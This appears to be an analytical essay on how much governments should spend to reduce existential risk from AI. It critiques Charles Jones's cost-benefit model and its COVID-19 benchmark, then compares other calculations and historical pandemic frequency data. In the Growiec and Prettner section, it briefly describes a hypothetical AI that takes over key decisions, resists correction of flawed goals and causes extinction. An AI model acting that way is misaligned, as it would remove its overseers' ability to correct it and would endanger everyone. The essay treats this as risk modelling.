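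Nobody knows the right values, so Jones ran 10 million simulations, each with values drawn at random from the ranges in the table. Recommended spending averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% in 65.1% of the runs and zero in 33.1%. Raising the top of the range for extinction risk from 2% to 10% increased the average to 20.7% and cut the share of runs with zero spending to 12.8%.

These percentages reflect the ranges that Jones chose. The simulations treat every value between 0% and 100% for the removable share as equally likely, but only because Jones had no reason to favour one over another. The percentages therefore don't establish a 65% chance that a budget of 1% of GDP is justified. The 8.1% average is also not a typical result, since it combines many zeros with some runs above 20%.

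The published chapter, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?* (Jones 2025), keeps the 4%, the 0.3%, the $10 million and the conclusion that spending at least 1% of GDP a year is justified in most scenarios. It extends the period in which the danger could arrive from the next decade to "the next decade or two". Jones's slides from August 2025 give the same simulation results as the March draft. In a talk that October, *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (Jones 2025), Jones claimed more modestly that it was "easy to justify" spending a third of 1% of GDP, or about $100 billion.

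### When the model recommends spending nothing

A third of the simulations recommend spending nothing because the first dollar already costs more than it is worth. Jones derives an approximate test for this. The best budget is zero when

*ξ × T × WTP < 1*

Willingness to pay (WTP) is the share of one year's GDP that people would pay to remove all of the removable risk. Jones calculates it for a 40-year-old with 40 years left to live. When the danger comes in ten years, that person will have 30 years left, which are worth about 120 years of consumption after discounting. The removable risk is half of 1%, so WTP is 0.5% × 120, or 60% of a year's GDP.

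The other two terms, ξ × T, measure how quickly the first dollars cut the removable risk. The whole product is therefore the first dollar's benefit divided by its cost. At the baseline it is 0.5 × 10 × 0.6 = 3, so the first dollar brings three dollars of benefit and the country should spend more. Later dollars bring less benefit, until at 15.8% of GDP the next dollar brings just one dollar of benefit.

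If safety spending is five times less effective, ξ falls from 0.5 to 0.1, the product falls from 3 to 0.6, and the best budget is zero. The same happens if only 10% of the risk can be removed instead of 50%. If the extinction risk is 0.1% instead of 1%, the product falls to 0.3.

A fivefold error in the assumed effectiveness of AI safety spending, which nobody has measured, is the difference between a budget of trillions of dollars a year and no budget. The result also depends on the value of life, but economists have spent decades estimating that, and their estimates for the same country rarely differ by a factor of five. There are no comparable studies to narrow the range for the effectiveness of AI safety spending.

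### A problem with the baseline

Even the baseline result of 15.8% is doubtful. The August slides restate the effectiveness assumption in a handy form: spending a year's GDP reduces the risk from 1% to 0.75%. That is a quarter of the risk, so the ordinary cost-benefit formula can show whether it is a good buy:

*$10 million × 340 million people × 1% × 25% = $8.5 trillion*

The model's recommended spending over the decade is more than one and a half times annual GDP, which is about $30 trillion, even though the purchase would cost more than three times what it is worth.

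This check is not in Jones's paper, and the discrepancy seems to come from the units. In the model, the country gives up part of its income in each of ten years, and all ten years of spending help lower the risk. But the model sets the value of a life at 180, which is $10 million measured in single years of consumption. To match the ten years of spending, it should be measured in ten-year periods, which makes it 18. Using 180 makes each life count for ten times as much as Jones intended.

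With the correction, the test for zero spending gives 0.3 at the baseline instead of 3, so the best budget is zero. Many more of the simulations would also give a best budget of zero. The 1.8% from the simple rule has the same problem. It is 1.8% of one year's consumption, or about $1,000 per person, which would be 0.18% a year if spread over a decade.

Large budgets can still survive the correction if the risk is higher. The survey of AI researchers that Jones cites has a median answer of 5% or 10%, depending on how the question was worded. At 5%, the corrected model recommends 8.3% of GDP a year. (Multiplying the risk by five and dividing the value of life by ten has the same effect as halving the risk, and Jones's own result for half the risk is 8.3%.)

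The smaller figure of $100 billion a year comes to $1 trillion over ten years. At $10 million per life, that spending has to save 100,000 American lives in expectation to justify its cost. This means lowering the chance of extinction by about 0.03 percentage points, or removing 3% of a 1% risk. Under Jones's baseline assumptions, $1 trillion would remove only about 1.1% of the risk, so the spending would have to be between two and three times as effective as Jones assumed. That is plausible, since the first dollars spent on a neglected problem often do more than later ones, but the spending is not "easy to justify" without some evidence of what it does.

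### What the 4% paid for

None of the model's results depend on the COVID-19 comparison. The paper uses it only to make large numbers seem familiar, so the value of life it implies is worth examining.

Jones does not calculate the implied value of a life, but it follows from his figures. Four per cent of $85,000 is $3,400 per person. If giving that up removed a 0.3% risk of death, the implied value is $3,400 ÷ 0.003, or about $1.1 million per life, a ninth of the official $10 million. Assuming that the sacrifice averted every death is also generous, because 0.3% is roughly the toll that Americans suffered *after* making it.

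A better calculation would use the deaths that Americans avoided. *The Impact of Vaccines and Behavior on US Cumulative Deaths from COVID-19* (Atkeson and Kissler, 2024) estimates that changes in behaviour and vaccination together saved close to 800,000 American lives. Lost output of $3,400 for each of 340 million people comes to about $1.2 trillion, or $1.4 million per life saved. The true figure could be higher, since the 4% leaves out the cost of the vaccines and what children lost when schools closed.

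Neither behaviour nor vaccines could have achieved this alone. Without the changes in behaviour, Atkeson and Kissler argue, most Americans would have caught the virus before the vaccines arrived. Without vaccines, caution would only have delayed the infections. The people who stayed at home in the spring of 2020 did not know whether a vaccine would come in time to make the delay worthwhile. Slowing down AI would similarly give safety research more time, with no guarantee that the research would succeed.

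The 4% is hard to treat as the most that Americans would have given up. Some chose to stay at home and might have sacrificed more, while others lost their income because a government or an employer closed their workplace. People also responded inconsistently to the danger. In late December 2020 daily deaths were 20% above their spring peak, but economic activity, which had plunged in the spring, was roughly steady. Americans may have been tired of the restrictions, or they may have found ways to avoid infection at a lower economic cost. A willingness to pay inferred from the spring would be very different from one inferred from the winter.

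Jones accepts part of this, writing that the pandemic was short and that there is "little sense" that the 4% was optimal. *Trading Off Consumption and COVID-19 Deaths* (Hall, Jones and Klenow, 2020) suggests that the 4% was far below the maximum. It calculates that a society that weighs everyone's welfare would give up 28% of a year's consumption to avoid all the deaths if the mortality rate were 0.44%, and 41% if it were 0.81%. But those figures also come from a model of how much life is worth, so they can't confirm that people were willing to pay that much, and the loss that economists observed was 4%.

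In an interview for Stanford's business school (Gilson 2026), Jones said that, whether or not the country spent the right amount, "it's very easy to justify spending fairly large amounts" to prevent deaths. That is fair as a point about scale. If Americans would pay for protection from AI at the COVID-19 rate of $1.1 million per life, removing a 1% risk of extinction would be worth about $11,000 to each of them. That is 13% of one year's GDP per head, or 1.3% of GDP a year over ten years. This is a lot of money, although the calculation again assumes that the spending removes the whole risk. At the official value per life, the same protection is worth more than a full year's GDP per head.

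The COVID-19 benchmark makes a much weaker case for AI spending than the official value of a statistical life does, but a much stronger one than matching the government's preparedness spending as a share of GDP. However, the AI budgets that Jones wants to justify would be spent before a catastrophe, and before COVID-19 the US government spent only about 0.013% of GDP on the four main preparedness budget lines.

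### Who gets the protection

Another objection to the benchmark, from Chevalier, is that people who stayed at home during the pandemic mostly reduced their own risk. They also protected others, because someone who avoids infection can't pass it on, but much of the benefit was their own. Protection from extinction, by contrast, goes to every country, whoever pays for it.

The protection is worth just as much to the country that pays for it when other countries share it. Jones counts only the value of American lives to Americans, which is the same whether or not Canadians also survive. But sharing does change the incentive to pay. Suppose two identical countries would each gain $100 billion from a safety programme. If it costs $150 billion, neither will buy it alone, even though together they would gain $200 billion. If it costs $80 billion, either country would be better off buying it than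 going without, but each would rather wait for the other to buy it.

Jones does not specify who does the spending. In the model, the fall in risk depends on total spending, and Chevalier suggests reading it as assuming that each government contributes in proportion to its GDP. On that reading, free-riding could change the answer a great deal. The United States produces roughly a quarter of the world's output. If it alone spent the recommended share, it would get about a quarter of the effect per dollar of its own GDP. The value in Jones's test would fall from 3 to 0.75, and by Jones's rule the country should then spend nothing. This is the most pessimistic case, since American spending may have an outsized effect on the risk because much of the world's advanced AI comes from American companies.

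Chevalier worries that if the United States slowed its AI development, poorer countries with more to gain from quick growth might take more risks rather than wait, undoing some of the benefit. With COVID-19, nobody had a comparable reason to spread the virus.

Competing AI companies face a similar problem. Jones described it to Gilson as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each company reasons that slowing down alone would not prevent a disaster, so it might as well race. Dividing the industry among more firms can make this worse. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn find in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* that doing so shifts a fixed pool of resources from safety to speed.

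Economists disagree about whether fear of a shared disaster can stop such a race. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) concludes that it can't. In its model, a catastrophe would hurt every competitor, whoever caused it, so the size of the catastrophe doesn't affect how soon each one chooses to deploy its AI. Fudenberg and Koh's model of two firms, summarised in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), is more hopeful, because although a low risk sustains endless racing, a high risk rules it out. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), the leading firm could show restraint by racing until it is a certain distance ahead of safety research, then pausing until either safety or its rival catches up. Even so, racing can remain an equilibrium when safety research advances almost as fast as AI can. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) argues that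 self-interest could drive governments towards a moratorium on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people.

Jones proposes a tax on GPUs, the chips that companies use to train and run AI, to fund safety research, and international agreements like those on nuclear weapons. The tax would help with the companies, which Jones says do not bear the full consequences of the risks they impose on everyone else. This is a good reason for public spending on AI safety that a comparison with COVID-19 budgets leaves out. But a national tax would not stop countries from free-riding on one another. An international agreement could, if governments were able to enforce it. Jones is not sure they would be, and asked Gilson how anyone could keep eight billion people from pressing a red button if they all had one.

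Free-riding is a smaller problem for AI disasters that stop short of extinction. If someone used AI to attack one country's power grid or to start an outbreak, a government that had invested in defences would protect its own citizens first, much as it could with vaccines. Jones's COVID-19 benchmark fits these disasters better than it fits the extinction in his model.

### What the money would buy

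Danial Lashkari, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, discussed the paper at a conference and called it "admirably bold". In *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"*, Lashkari accepts that the parallel is thought-provoking but argues that COVID-19 was killing identifiable people, while the danger from AI is "more contingent/speculative". Lashkari also argues that the cost of fighting COVID-19 was well defined, while it is less clear what an investment in AI safety would consist of.

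Jones has a reasonable answer to doubts about the risk, telling Gilson that one does not need to believe in a 90% chance of disaster because even 1% is enough to justify large expenditures. The simulations also include very low risks, but they do not establish whether the range itself is right. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) criticizes this kind of work for assuming that a superintelligence with the wrong goals would harm people, without considering what it would gain by doing so. Lashkari asks how to act when nobody trusts the odds, and notes that societies learn about a new technology as they adopt it. Jones's model has a single decision at the start, so it can't show whether a country should spend a little now and more later if the danger looks worse.

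Lashkari also raises climate change as a possible parallel. The United States spends about 0.6% to 1.2% of GDP on preventing and reducing it, at least 50 times the share it spends on pandemic preparedness. The upper end is close to Jones's 1%. But climate trends are more predictable than AI's, and the damage is more concrete. It is also easier to identify what climate spending buys, such as wind turbines, than what $300 billion spent on AI safety would buy.

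DT Next's *Future-proofing*, a syndicated New York Times column, points out that Jones does not say how to spend the money. It guesses that the money would go to computer scientists, lawyers, diplomats and computing power, and cites an estimate that the world had spent a little over $100 million in the previous year on reducing existential risk from AI. A budget of 1% of American GDP would be about 3,000 times as much. There may not be enough qualified people to spend it well, and some of it could do harm. One commenter on *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, would be very worried about a sudden $100 billion a year, because people who work on AI risk already accuse one another of making it worse. Jones's model excludes this possibility by assuming that more spending always lowers the risk.

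In *I think we will be ok*, the economist Joshua Gans writes that he came away from Jones's presentation of the paper thinking that the only known way to deal with the risk from superintelligence was to slow AI progress dramatically. He thought this would not happen because AI is too valuable. If that is right, a safety budget is the wrong way to think about the problem. Lashkari makes the related point that most proposals for reducing the risk would also affect how fast companies develop AI, while Jones treats the pace of AI as given and safety as a separate purchase.

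However, slowing down also has a cost, so it can go into a cost-benefit calculation. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Li Gan, 2026) measures safety spending in computing power. An AI company divides its chips among serving customers, building stronger models and making models safer. Extra safety research must take chips from one of the other two uses, and its cost is the service that customers lose, either immediately or because better models arrive later. This defines the investment more precisely than a percentage of GDP does, and it covers both a safety budget and a slowdown.

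Gan's scenario also suggests that safety could be much cheaper than Jones assumes. In it, humans could permanently lose control of AI during 18 months of very rapid progress. Giving up 11.5% of the AI services that customers would have received in those months lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if the initial risk is smaller. This removes about a third of the risk in the first case and almost half in the second, whereas spending an entire year's GDP removes a quarter in Jones's baseline. Total investment in AI was about 1% of American GDP when Lashkari discussed the paper, so unless AI services become a far larger part of the economy, the cost in Gan's scenario is a small fraction of the cost in Jones's.

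Gan built the scenario from judgements about the risk and does not present the results as estimates, so the scenario can't establish how effective safety spending is. But if spending a few per cent of GDP could remove a third of a 1% risk, the benefit at the official value of a life would be about $11 trillion, many times the cost. If removing a quarter of the risk takes a year's GDP, even the first dollar spent returns less than a dollar of benefit.

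## Cost-benefit calculations that do not rely on pandemic spending

Writers besides Jones have argued for spending on catastrophe risks without relying on pandemic spending. If one of these arguments succeeds, it doesn't matter much whether the pandemic benchmark transfers to AI.

### An ordinary cost-benefit test

Longtermists, who are particularly concerned with humanity's distant future, often argue that extinction would be terrible because it would prevent so many future lives. Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley think a democracy should not rely on this argument, because a government that accepted it would have to impose enormous burdens on its citizens for tiny reductions in risk. They therefore count only American lives, at values that US agencies already use.

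The calculation uses the philosopher Toby Ord's odds for the next 100 years: 10% for a catastrophe from AI, 3% for an engineered pandemic and 5% for a full-scale nuclear war. If the three risks are independent, the chance of avoiding all of them is 0.90 × 0.97 × 0.95, or 83%. The chance of at least one is therefore 17%, or about 1.85% per decade if the risk is constant. Each catastrophe would kill at least 5 billion people out of a world population of under 9 billion, so the average American has about a 1% chance of dying in one within ten years, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

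Their package of measures would cost less than $400 billion over the decade. They ask the reader to imagine a huge number of worlds that match everything we know about this one and differ in what we don't know. They claim that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least 1 in 1,000 of them, a cut of 0.1 percentage points. The benefit follows in four steps:

- A cut of 0.1 points, multiplied by the 5/9 of people who would die, lowers each American's risk of death by about 0.055 points.
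- Across 330 million Americans, that saves 181,500 lives in expectation.
- At $7 million per life, the bottom of the Department of Transportation's range for 2021, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
- If the benefit arrives only at the end of the decade, discounting at 7% a year reduces it to $646 billion.

The package passes a cost-benefit test, with $1.60 of benefit for each dollar of cost. About 80% of the years of life saved would go to Americans who are already alive, so the package would still pass if only their benefits, worth $517 billion, were counted.

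None of the four steps uses Ord's odds. The benefit depends on how many percentage points of risk the package removes, and the size of the original risk matters only for judging whether that reduction is believable. A cut of 0.1 percentage points is about 5% of Ord's 1.85%. If the true risk were a tenth as large, the same cut would remove more than half of it, which is much harder to believe.

### Is 1.6 to 1 enough?

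When Shulman and Thornley posted a draft online, a former British official who had spent years lobbying the UK government on risk policy objected that a benefit-cost ratio of 1.6 to 1 was too low. The official argued that governments have overheads and often botch projects that looked good on paper, and that the public prefers money in hand. The official suggested 3 to 1 as a reasonable bar and 5 to 1 as a good case, and cited an average return of 8.3 to 1 for public health programmes as evidence that a minister with $400 billion to spend would have better options.

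Thornley replied that the aim was to see how conservative the assumptions could be while still giving a benefit-cost ratio above 1. He put the ratio above 5, and perhaps above 10, on more reasonable assumptions. The 2025 text of the chapter gives a ratio of over 20 if the package cuts the risk by 0.5 percentage points, a life is valued at $11.8 million and the discount rate is 3%.

This only partly answers the objection, because most of the improvement comes from assuming a cut in risk of 0.5 points instead of 0.1. If the cut stays at 0.1 and only the other two assumptions change, the ratio is about 4, which meets the practitioner's lower threshold but not the higher one.

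### How little of the package is about AI

The itemised costs come to $320 billion, which Shulman and Thornley round up generously.

| Part of the package | Cost over ten years |
|---|---|
| Biden administration's 2023 plan against biological threats, extended to ten years | $176.4 billion |
| National network to detect new pathogens in water and sewage | $122.4 billion |
| Larger budget for the Biological Weapons Convention | $0.8 billion |
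| Measures against nuclear war | up to $10 billion |
| AI safety and governance | up to $10 billion |

AI accounts for more than half of the risk by Ord's estimates and about 3% of the cost. Nearly all the rest of the money goes to biological threats, and that spending can be justified without Ord's estimates. COVID-19 cost the United States a total of $16 trillion, by one estimate. If such a pandemic comes once a century, cutting the yearly risk from 1% to 0.8% is worth $32 billion a year, slightly more than the biological measures would cost.

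Only the pandemic measures can pass a cost-benefit test on the historical record alone, and evaluating them in one package with the AI measures hides this difference. The whole 0.1-point cut could come from better vaccines and sewage monitoring, in which case the calculation would not show whether AI safety research is worth its $10 billion.

### A planner who would give up a tenth of consumption

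Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner treat AI separately. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, a benevolent planner decides for all of humanity, and AI can cause extinction in two ways. It could take over the world's important decisions with goals that conflict with human survival, and kill everyone at once. Or it could begin with good goals but resist correction when they turn out to be flawed, and cause extinction later. The total risk is

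*p(doom) = p₁ × p₂ × [p₃ + (1 − p₃) × p₄]*

Here *p₁* is the chance that AI able to do all economically valuable work arrives, *p₂* the chance that it then takes over, *p₃* the chance that its goals are wrong from the start, and *p₄* the chance that an AI with good goals can't be corrected. If all four are 50%, the risk of doom is 19%.

The planner compares a risky takeover with one that is certain to go well and makes everyone vastly richer. Willingness to pay is the share of consumption the planner would give up each year forever to guarantee the good outcome. Willingness to pay is at least 10% for every growth rate and discount rate in the paper when *p₃* and *p₄* are both 1% and the delayed extinction would come after 50 years. It is 25% with growth of 30% a year and a discount rate of 3%.

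Growiec and Prettner associate these low odds with the AI scientist Yann LeCun, who puts the risk of doom below 0.01%. But the two 1% risks, which total about 2%, apply only once AI has taken over. In the paper's illustration of LeCun's view, the chance that a takeover ever happens is 0.5%. A planner who did not yet know whether it would happen should therefore pay much less. Putting that 0.5% into the model's formula reduces the 25% to about 0.14% of consumption a year, or about $27 billion for the United States, which is still seven times the four main pandemic budget lines.

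A bigger problem is that the 10% is what the planner would pay to remove the whole risk, which no safety budget can do. The model doesn't include how much a given sum would lower the odds, so it can show that safety is very valuable but not how much to spend on it.

The same mathematics can put a rough price on a smaller cut. The planner has logarithmic utility, meaning that each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of satisfaction. For a small immediate risk of extinction, this implies

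*share of consumption ≈ 1 − e^(−points of risk removed × L)*

*L* measures how much the planner values the future, and it is about 20.8 with 30% growth and a 3% discount rate. Reducing risk by 0.1 percentage points is then worth about 2% of consumption, or roughly $390 billion every year for the United States. Shulman and Thornley value a cut of the same size at $646 billion in total. The figures differ mainly because the planner counts an endless future in which consumption grows by 30% a year, while Shulman and Thornley count American lives at today's prices. Someone who doubts that AI will bring such growth should also doubt the figure of $390 billion a year.

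*L* also has a strange input. The published results imply that people today consume about 47,000 times what they need to survive. The conclusion does not depend on this multiple, because reducing it to 47 would lower the 25% to about 18%.

Stronger risk aversion has a much larger effect. At the level Growiec and Prettner consider realistic, the planner would pay almost everything to avoid extinction. If money couldn't remove the risk, the planner would build the AI only if the chance of immediate extinction was below about 0.28%. Above that threshold, the sensible choice is not to build the AI, so the question is no longer how large the safety budget should be.

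### Why two good projects can make a bad pair

Each of these calculations considers one programme at a time. *Averting Catastrophes* (Martin and Pindyck, 2015) shows that this can give the wrong answer when the programmes are large. Its simplest example has two disasters, which could be a pandemic and an AI catastrophe. Each is certain to happen at a future date unless averted, and would halve consumption. Averting either one costs 35% of consumption, both today and at that date. Welfare is −(1 ÷ consumption today + 1 ÷ consumption later), so a number closer to zero is better.

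| | Consumption today | Consumption later | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avert neither | 1.00 | 0.25 | −5.00 |
| Avert one | 0.65 | 0.33 | −4.62 |
| Avert both | 0.42 | 0.42 | −4.73 |

Each project passes a cost-benefit test when judged alone, because society would give up 40% of consumption to avert either disaster while the other still threatens, and averting it costs 35%. Averting both disasters is better than doing nothing but worse than averting just one.

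The threat of a pandemic makes protection from AI more valuable, because a pandemic would leave people poorer, and poorer people suffer more from a further loss. Once the pandemic threat is removed, averting the AI catastrophe is worth only 33% of consumption, which is less than it would cost. For the same reason, society would pay 60% of consumption to avert both disasters, rather than the 80% obtained by adding the two separate figures.

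Martin and Pindyck turn this into a rule. If a government is already averting one catastrophe, it should avert another only if

*benefit of the second ÷ cost of the second > 1 + benefit of the first*

with benefits and costs measured as proportional changes in welfare. Their rough numbers for a "mega-virus" give an idea of what this means for an AI budget. They assume a 2% chance each year of a pandemic that kills 3.5% of people on average, and guess that averting it would cost 2% of consumption. At moderate risk aversion, a government that averted this pandemic should require about $1.20 of benefit for each dollar spent on AI. At high risk aversion, it should require about $3, and Shulman and Thornley's conservative 1.6 to 1 would fail.

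Real preparedness removes only part of the risk. If it removes a quarter, the bar for AI is about 1.05 at moderate risk aversion and 1.5 at high risk aversion. For programmes close to today's size, this correction is small compared with the uncertainty about what AI safety spending achieves. It would matter much more if a government spent Jones's 8% or 16% of GDP on AI safety while also paying to prevent pandemics, climate change and nuclear terrorism.

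Governments also can't avoid the problem by funding the best project first and then working down the list. In another of Martin and Pindyck's examples, a government facing three catastrophes would do best to avert the two less serious ones and accept the worst, even though it should avert the worst if it could avert only one. The fact that pandemic budgets are decades older than AI budgets doesn't justify setting the pandemic budget first and giving AI whatever is left.

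Martin and Pindyck apply the theory to seven catastrophes, which do not include AI. At moderate risk aversion, the amounts society would pay to avert each one separately add up to 46% of consumption, but it would pay only 34% to avert all seven together. The best choice at that level is to avert five, leaving out earthquakes and climate change. At high risk aversion, the best choice includes climate change but not bioterrorism. Averting the mega-virus is part of the best choice at both levels.

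Martin and Pindyck's theory might not apply to AI if AI threatens extinction, because their disasters leave survivors who are poorer, whereas extinction leaves nobody whose consumption a pandemic programme could protect. Growiec and Prettner point out that a constant background risk of extinction works like a higher discount rate. If so, making AI safer would make pandemic preparedness slightly more valuable, because people would be more likely to be around to benefit from it. The effect is small, since an extinction risk of 1% per decade adds only about 0.1 percentage points to the discount rate. But it suggests that the two budgets compete mainly when most people would survive the AI catastrophe.

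### Catastrophes that kill

The 2015 theory treats every disaster as a loss of consumption and converts deaths into an equivalent loss. Pindyck and Martin (2017), in *Averting Catastrophes that Kill*, model deaths directly. They assume the value of a statistical life is seven times a person's lifetime consumption. With that value and moderate risk aversion, an event that kills 5% of the population is as bad as one that cuts everybody's consumption by 26%.

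Deaths therefore raise willingness to pay. They also make projects more interdependent, because bigger benefits from one project make the next harder to justify. Pindyck and Martin suggest that averting a major pandemic might crowd out a policy against extreme climate change. It could presumably crowd out an AI programme in the same way.

In a later version of this work, *Welfare Costs of Catastrophes* (Martin and Pindyck, 2019), willingness to pay to avoid major pandemics is at least 10% of annual consumption. For an American, that is about $5,600 a year, or about 500 times what the government spends per person on the four main preparedness lines. Much of the gap exists because the $5,600 would buy complete safety from major pandemics and the budget doesn't. Even so, the gap is a reason to doubt that preparedness budgets show the most people would pay to avoid pandemics, let alone an AI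 catastrophe.

The method fails near extinction. Pindyck and Martin treat a death as an 88% drop in that person's consumption, so everyone dying would count as no worse than everyone living on 12% of their current consumption. They warn that people would pay much more to avoid a high chance of dying than the value of a statistical life implies.

### How much depends on the value of a life

None of these calculations infers the value of a life from what a country budgeted for pandemics or gave up during one, so they avoid the doubts about what that spending reveals. But Shulman and Thornley, like Jones, apply a value measured on small everyday risks to a very large risk, and they have to guess how much the spending would reduce it.

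The table shows how much of the AI risk a budget would have to remove to break even at each of the two values of a life. It keeps Shulman and Thornley's other conservative assumptions and uses Ord's odds for AI, about 1% per decade. The right-hand column uses the $1.1 million per life implied by Jones's COVID-19 figures.

| AI safety budget per year | Share of the risk to remove, at $7 million per life | At $1.1 million per life |
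|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 0.15% | 0.9% |
| $10 billion | 1.5% | 9% |
| $100 billion | 15% | 94% |

A budget of $1 billion a year, about a hundred times what the American AI centre gets, looks easy to justify with either value if the odds are roughly right and the money does some good. A government wouldn't need a pandemic benchmark to defend it. At $100 billion a year, the choice of value matters a great deal, because the programme would have to remove about a seventh of the risk to be justified under the official value and almost all of it under the COVID-19 value.

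## How likely each catastrophe is: historical records and expert forecasts

An AI safety budget of $1 billion a year is easy to justify if the chance of an AI catastrophe is about 1% per decade, but that figure is one philosopher's judgement. For pandemics, researchers can count epidemics recorded over centuries. This record is a good guide to the chance of another COVID-19 but is much less reliable for far deadlier pandemics, which account for most of the expected deaths.

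### Four centuries of epidemics

*Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics* (Marani, Katul and colleagues, 2021) compiles a record of epidemics since 1600 and measures the intensity of each as deaths per year divided by the world's population. At today's population, an intensity of 1 per thousand is about 8 million deaths a year.

They studied how intensity varied across 395 epidemics up to 1945. They left out later ones because vaccines and modern drugs changed how epidemics end. They had death counts for 182 epidemics, knew that another 108 had each killed fewer than 10,000 people, and had only dates for the other 105.

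In the curve fitted to these data, the chance of exceeding a given intensity is, for severe epidemics, roughly proportional to that intensity raised to the power −0.71, so an epidemic ten times as intense is about a fifth as likely. This pattern held across the whole period, but the number of epidemics per year varied ninefold. Marani and colleagues therefore combined the pattern with the number of outbreaks in each year from 2000 to 2019. If each epidemic has a probability *P* of staying below some intensity, and *n* of them start in a year, the chance that all of them stay below it is *Pⁿ*. Averaging this over the twenty years and subtracting it from 1 gives the yearly probability of at least one epidemic reaching that intensity.

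By this method, an epidemic as intense as COVID-19 comes once in 59 years on average, or a 1.7% chance each year. One as intense as the 1918 influenza comes once in 400 years, or 0.25% a year. In 1918, that interval was shorter, at 91 years, because new epidemics were more frequent then.

The paper's best-known number, a 38% chance of experiencing a pandemic like COVID-19 in a lifetime, is for an event eight times as intense as COVID-19 was. That is a rough guess at how intense COVID-19 might have been in some countries without lockdowns and other precautions. For the intensity the world experienced, the same formula gives 1 − (58/59)¹⁰⁰, or 82% over a hundred-year life.

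Marani and colleagues estimate that the average wait for a pandemic like the one in 1918 is 332 to 489 years. The range is narrow because it accounts only for errors in the historical death counts, not for the possibility that medicine has made 1918 a poor guide or that new diseases will emerge more often. If new diseases emerged three times as often, the average wait would drop to 127 years.

### From yearly odds to expected deaths

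A budget calculation also needs the number of deaths. Madhav, Oppenheim and colleagues (2023), in *Estimated Future Mortality from Pathogens of Epidemic and Pandemic Potential*, estimated it by simulating 100,000 versions of the next year. Each simulated outbreak starts with randomly drawn properties and spreads through a model of the world's population, travel and medical care. In the simulations, respiratory pandemics kill an average of 2.5 million people a year.

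Very few years are close to that average. In a later version of the work, Madhav and colleagues report that half the simulated outbreaks kill about 120 people each, while the 1.4% that kill more than 50 million account for 68% of all deaths.

An older estimate, *Pandemic risk* (Fan, Jamison and Summers, 2017), is much lower.

| | Yearly odds, COVID-19 scale | Yearly odds, 1918 scale | Expected deaths per year, worldwide |
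|---|---|---|---|
| *Pandemic risk* | no estimate | 0.5–1% | 720,000 (influenza only) |
| Marani and colleagues | 1.7% | 0.25% | no estimate |
| Madhav and colleagues | 2–3% | 0.3–0.5% | 2.5 million |

In the last row, a 1918-scale pandemic is one that kills 1.7% of the world's population, the share implied by the death toll that Marani and colleagues use. The three studies' estimates of the odds of such a pandemic differ by a factor of two to four. Shulman and Thornley's estimate of 1% a year for a pandemic like COVID-19 is a little below the other estimates. The estimates agree fairly well for events this rare.

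Estimates of expected deaths differ more. Madhav and colleagues estimate 71,000 a year for the United States alone, while a calculation that counts only a repeat of COVID-19 once a century gives 12,000. The same American preparedness budget works out to about $320,000 per expected death using the lower estimate and about $54,000 using the higher one.

REPPARE, a research group at the University of Leeds, thinks the higher number is badly inflated. Its *When models and reality clash* (2024) objects that hypothetical disasters account for most of the average, and that no respiratory pandemic in recorded history is known to have killed hundreds of millions. It adds that most victims of the 1918 flu probably died of bacterial infections that antibiotics can now treat. The simulated average is also higher than the death toll of tuberculosis, about 1.3 million people a year.

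The past century gives this objection some support. In the simulations, a pandemic with at least 25 million deaths has a 2.6% chance of occurring each year. At that rate, the chance of a century without one is only about 7%, yet by most counts the world has not had one since the 1918 influenza. Madhav and colleagues could reply that travel and contact with wild animals have raised the risk, but REPPARE argues that better tests explain much of the apparent rise in outbreaks.

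The same check is useless for the largest events. In the simulations, an event that kills at least 100 million people has a 0.6% chance of happening each year, so even if the model were exactly right, there would be a 55% chance of a century passing without one. Such events account for 45% of the expected deaths. Outsiders also can't rerun the simulations, because Ginkgo Bioworks, the company behind them, keeps the code private. A *Lancet* commission still drew on them for its account of pandemic risk in *Global health 2050*.

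### When past averages mislead

A single event can dominate the average death toll from outbreaks. *Natural Spillover Risk and Disease Outbreaks* describes an estimate of 3.3 million deaths a year from outbreaks since 1918, and notes that including the 1918 influenza raises the estimate almost tenfold.

Cirillo and Taleb (2020), in *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases*, argue that epidemics in general behave this way. They collected 72 epidemics since 429 BC that killed at least a thousand people each. The median death toll was 76,000 and the mean was 4.9 million. The worst car accident's share of all car accident deaths shrinks towards zero as data accumulate, but the worst epidemic's share of all epidemic deaths doesn't. The Black Death still accounts for more than a third of the deaths in their data.

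In their fitted curve, the chance of exceeding a given death toll falls so slowly as the toll rises that the average toll is infinite. This happens whenever the power is between 0 and −1, as it is in Marani and colleagues' curve too. An infinite average would make a cost-benefit calculation useless, because it would justify any budget. *On Single Point Forecasts for Fat-Tailed Variables* (2020) connects the result to the "dismal theorem", an economic argument that expected losses from some disasters have no limit.

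But an epidemic can't kill more people than are alive. When Cirillo and Taleb impose that limit, the average is 7 million deaths per epidemic instead of 4.9 million. They conclude that governments should plan for extremes, as the Dutch do when they build dykes for the highest seas, rather than rely on averages.

*Scientific comment on "Tail risk of contagious diseases"* (Corral, 2020) found that a log-normal curve, which has a finite average, fits the same 72 epidemics equally well. Artificial data drawn from that curve also reproduced the patterns that Cirillo and Taleb took as signs of an infinite average. The historical record is too short to determine which curve is right.

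This matters less for a budget than it might seem. Corral's curve implies an average of about 25 million deaths per epidemic, but more than half of that comes from epidemics that would kill more people than exist. Capping each epidemic's death toll at the world's population lowers the average to about 14 million, which is almost three times the historical average. Corral's supposedly less extreme curve therefore gives a higher average than Cirillo and Taleb's. Both curves suggest that a government relying on the historical average is underestimating the danger, perhaps by a factor of 1.4 to 3.

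Estimates for epidemics worse than any on record are extrapolations. In a conference abstract, Marani and colleagues calculate that a pandemic killing most of humanity occurs on average at least once every 12,000 years, assuming a vaccine or treatment takes a year. That is more than 0.08% per decade, but such a pandemic would be nearly 90 times as intense as the 1918 influenza.

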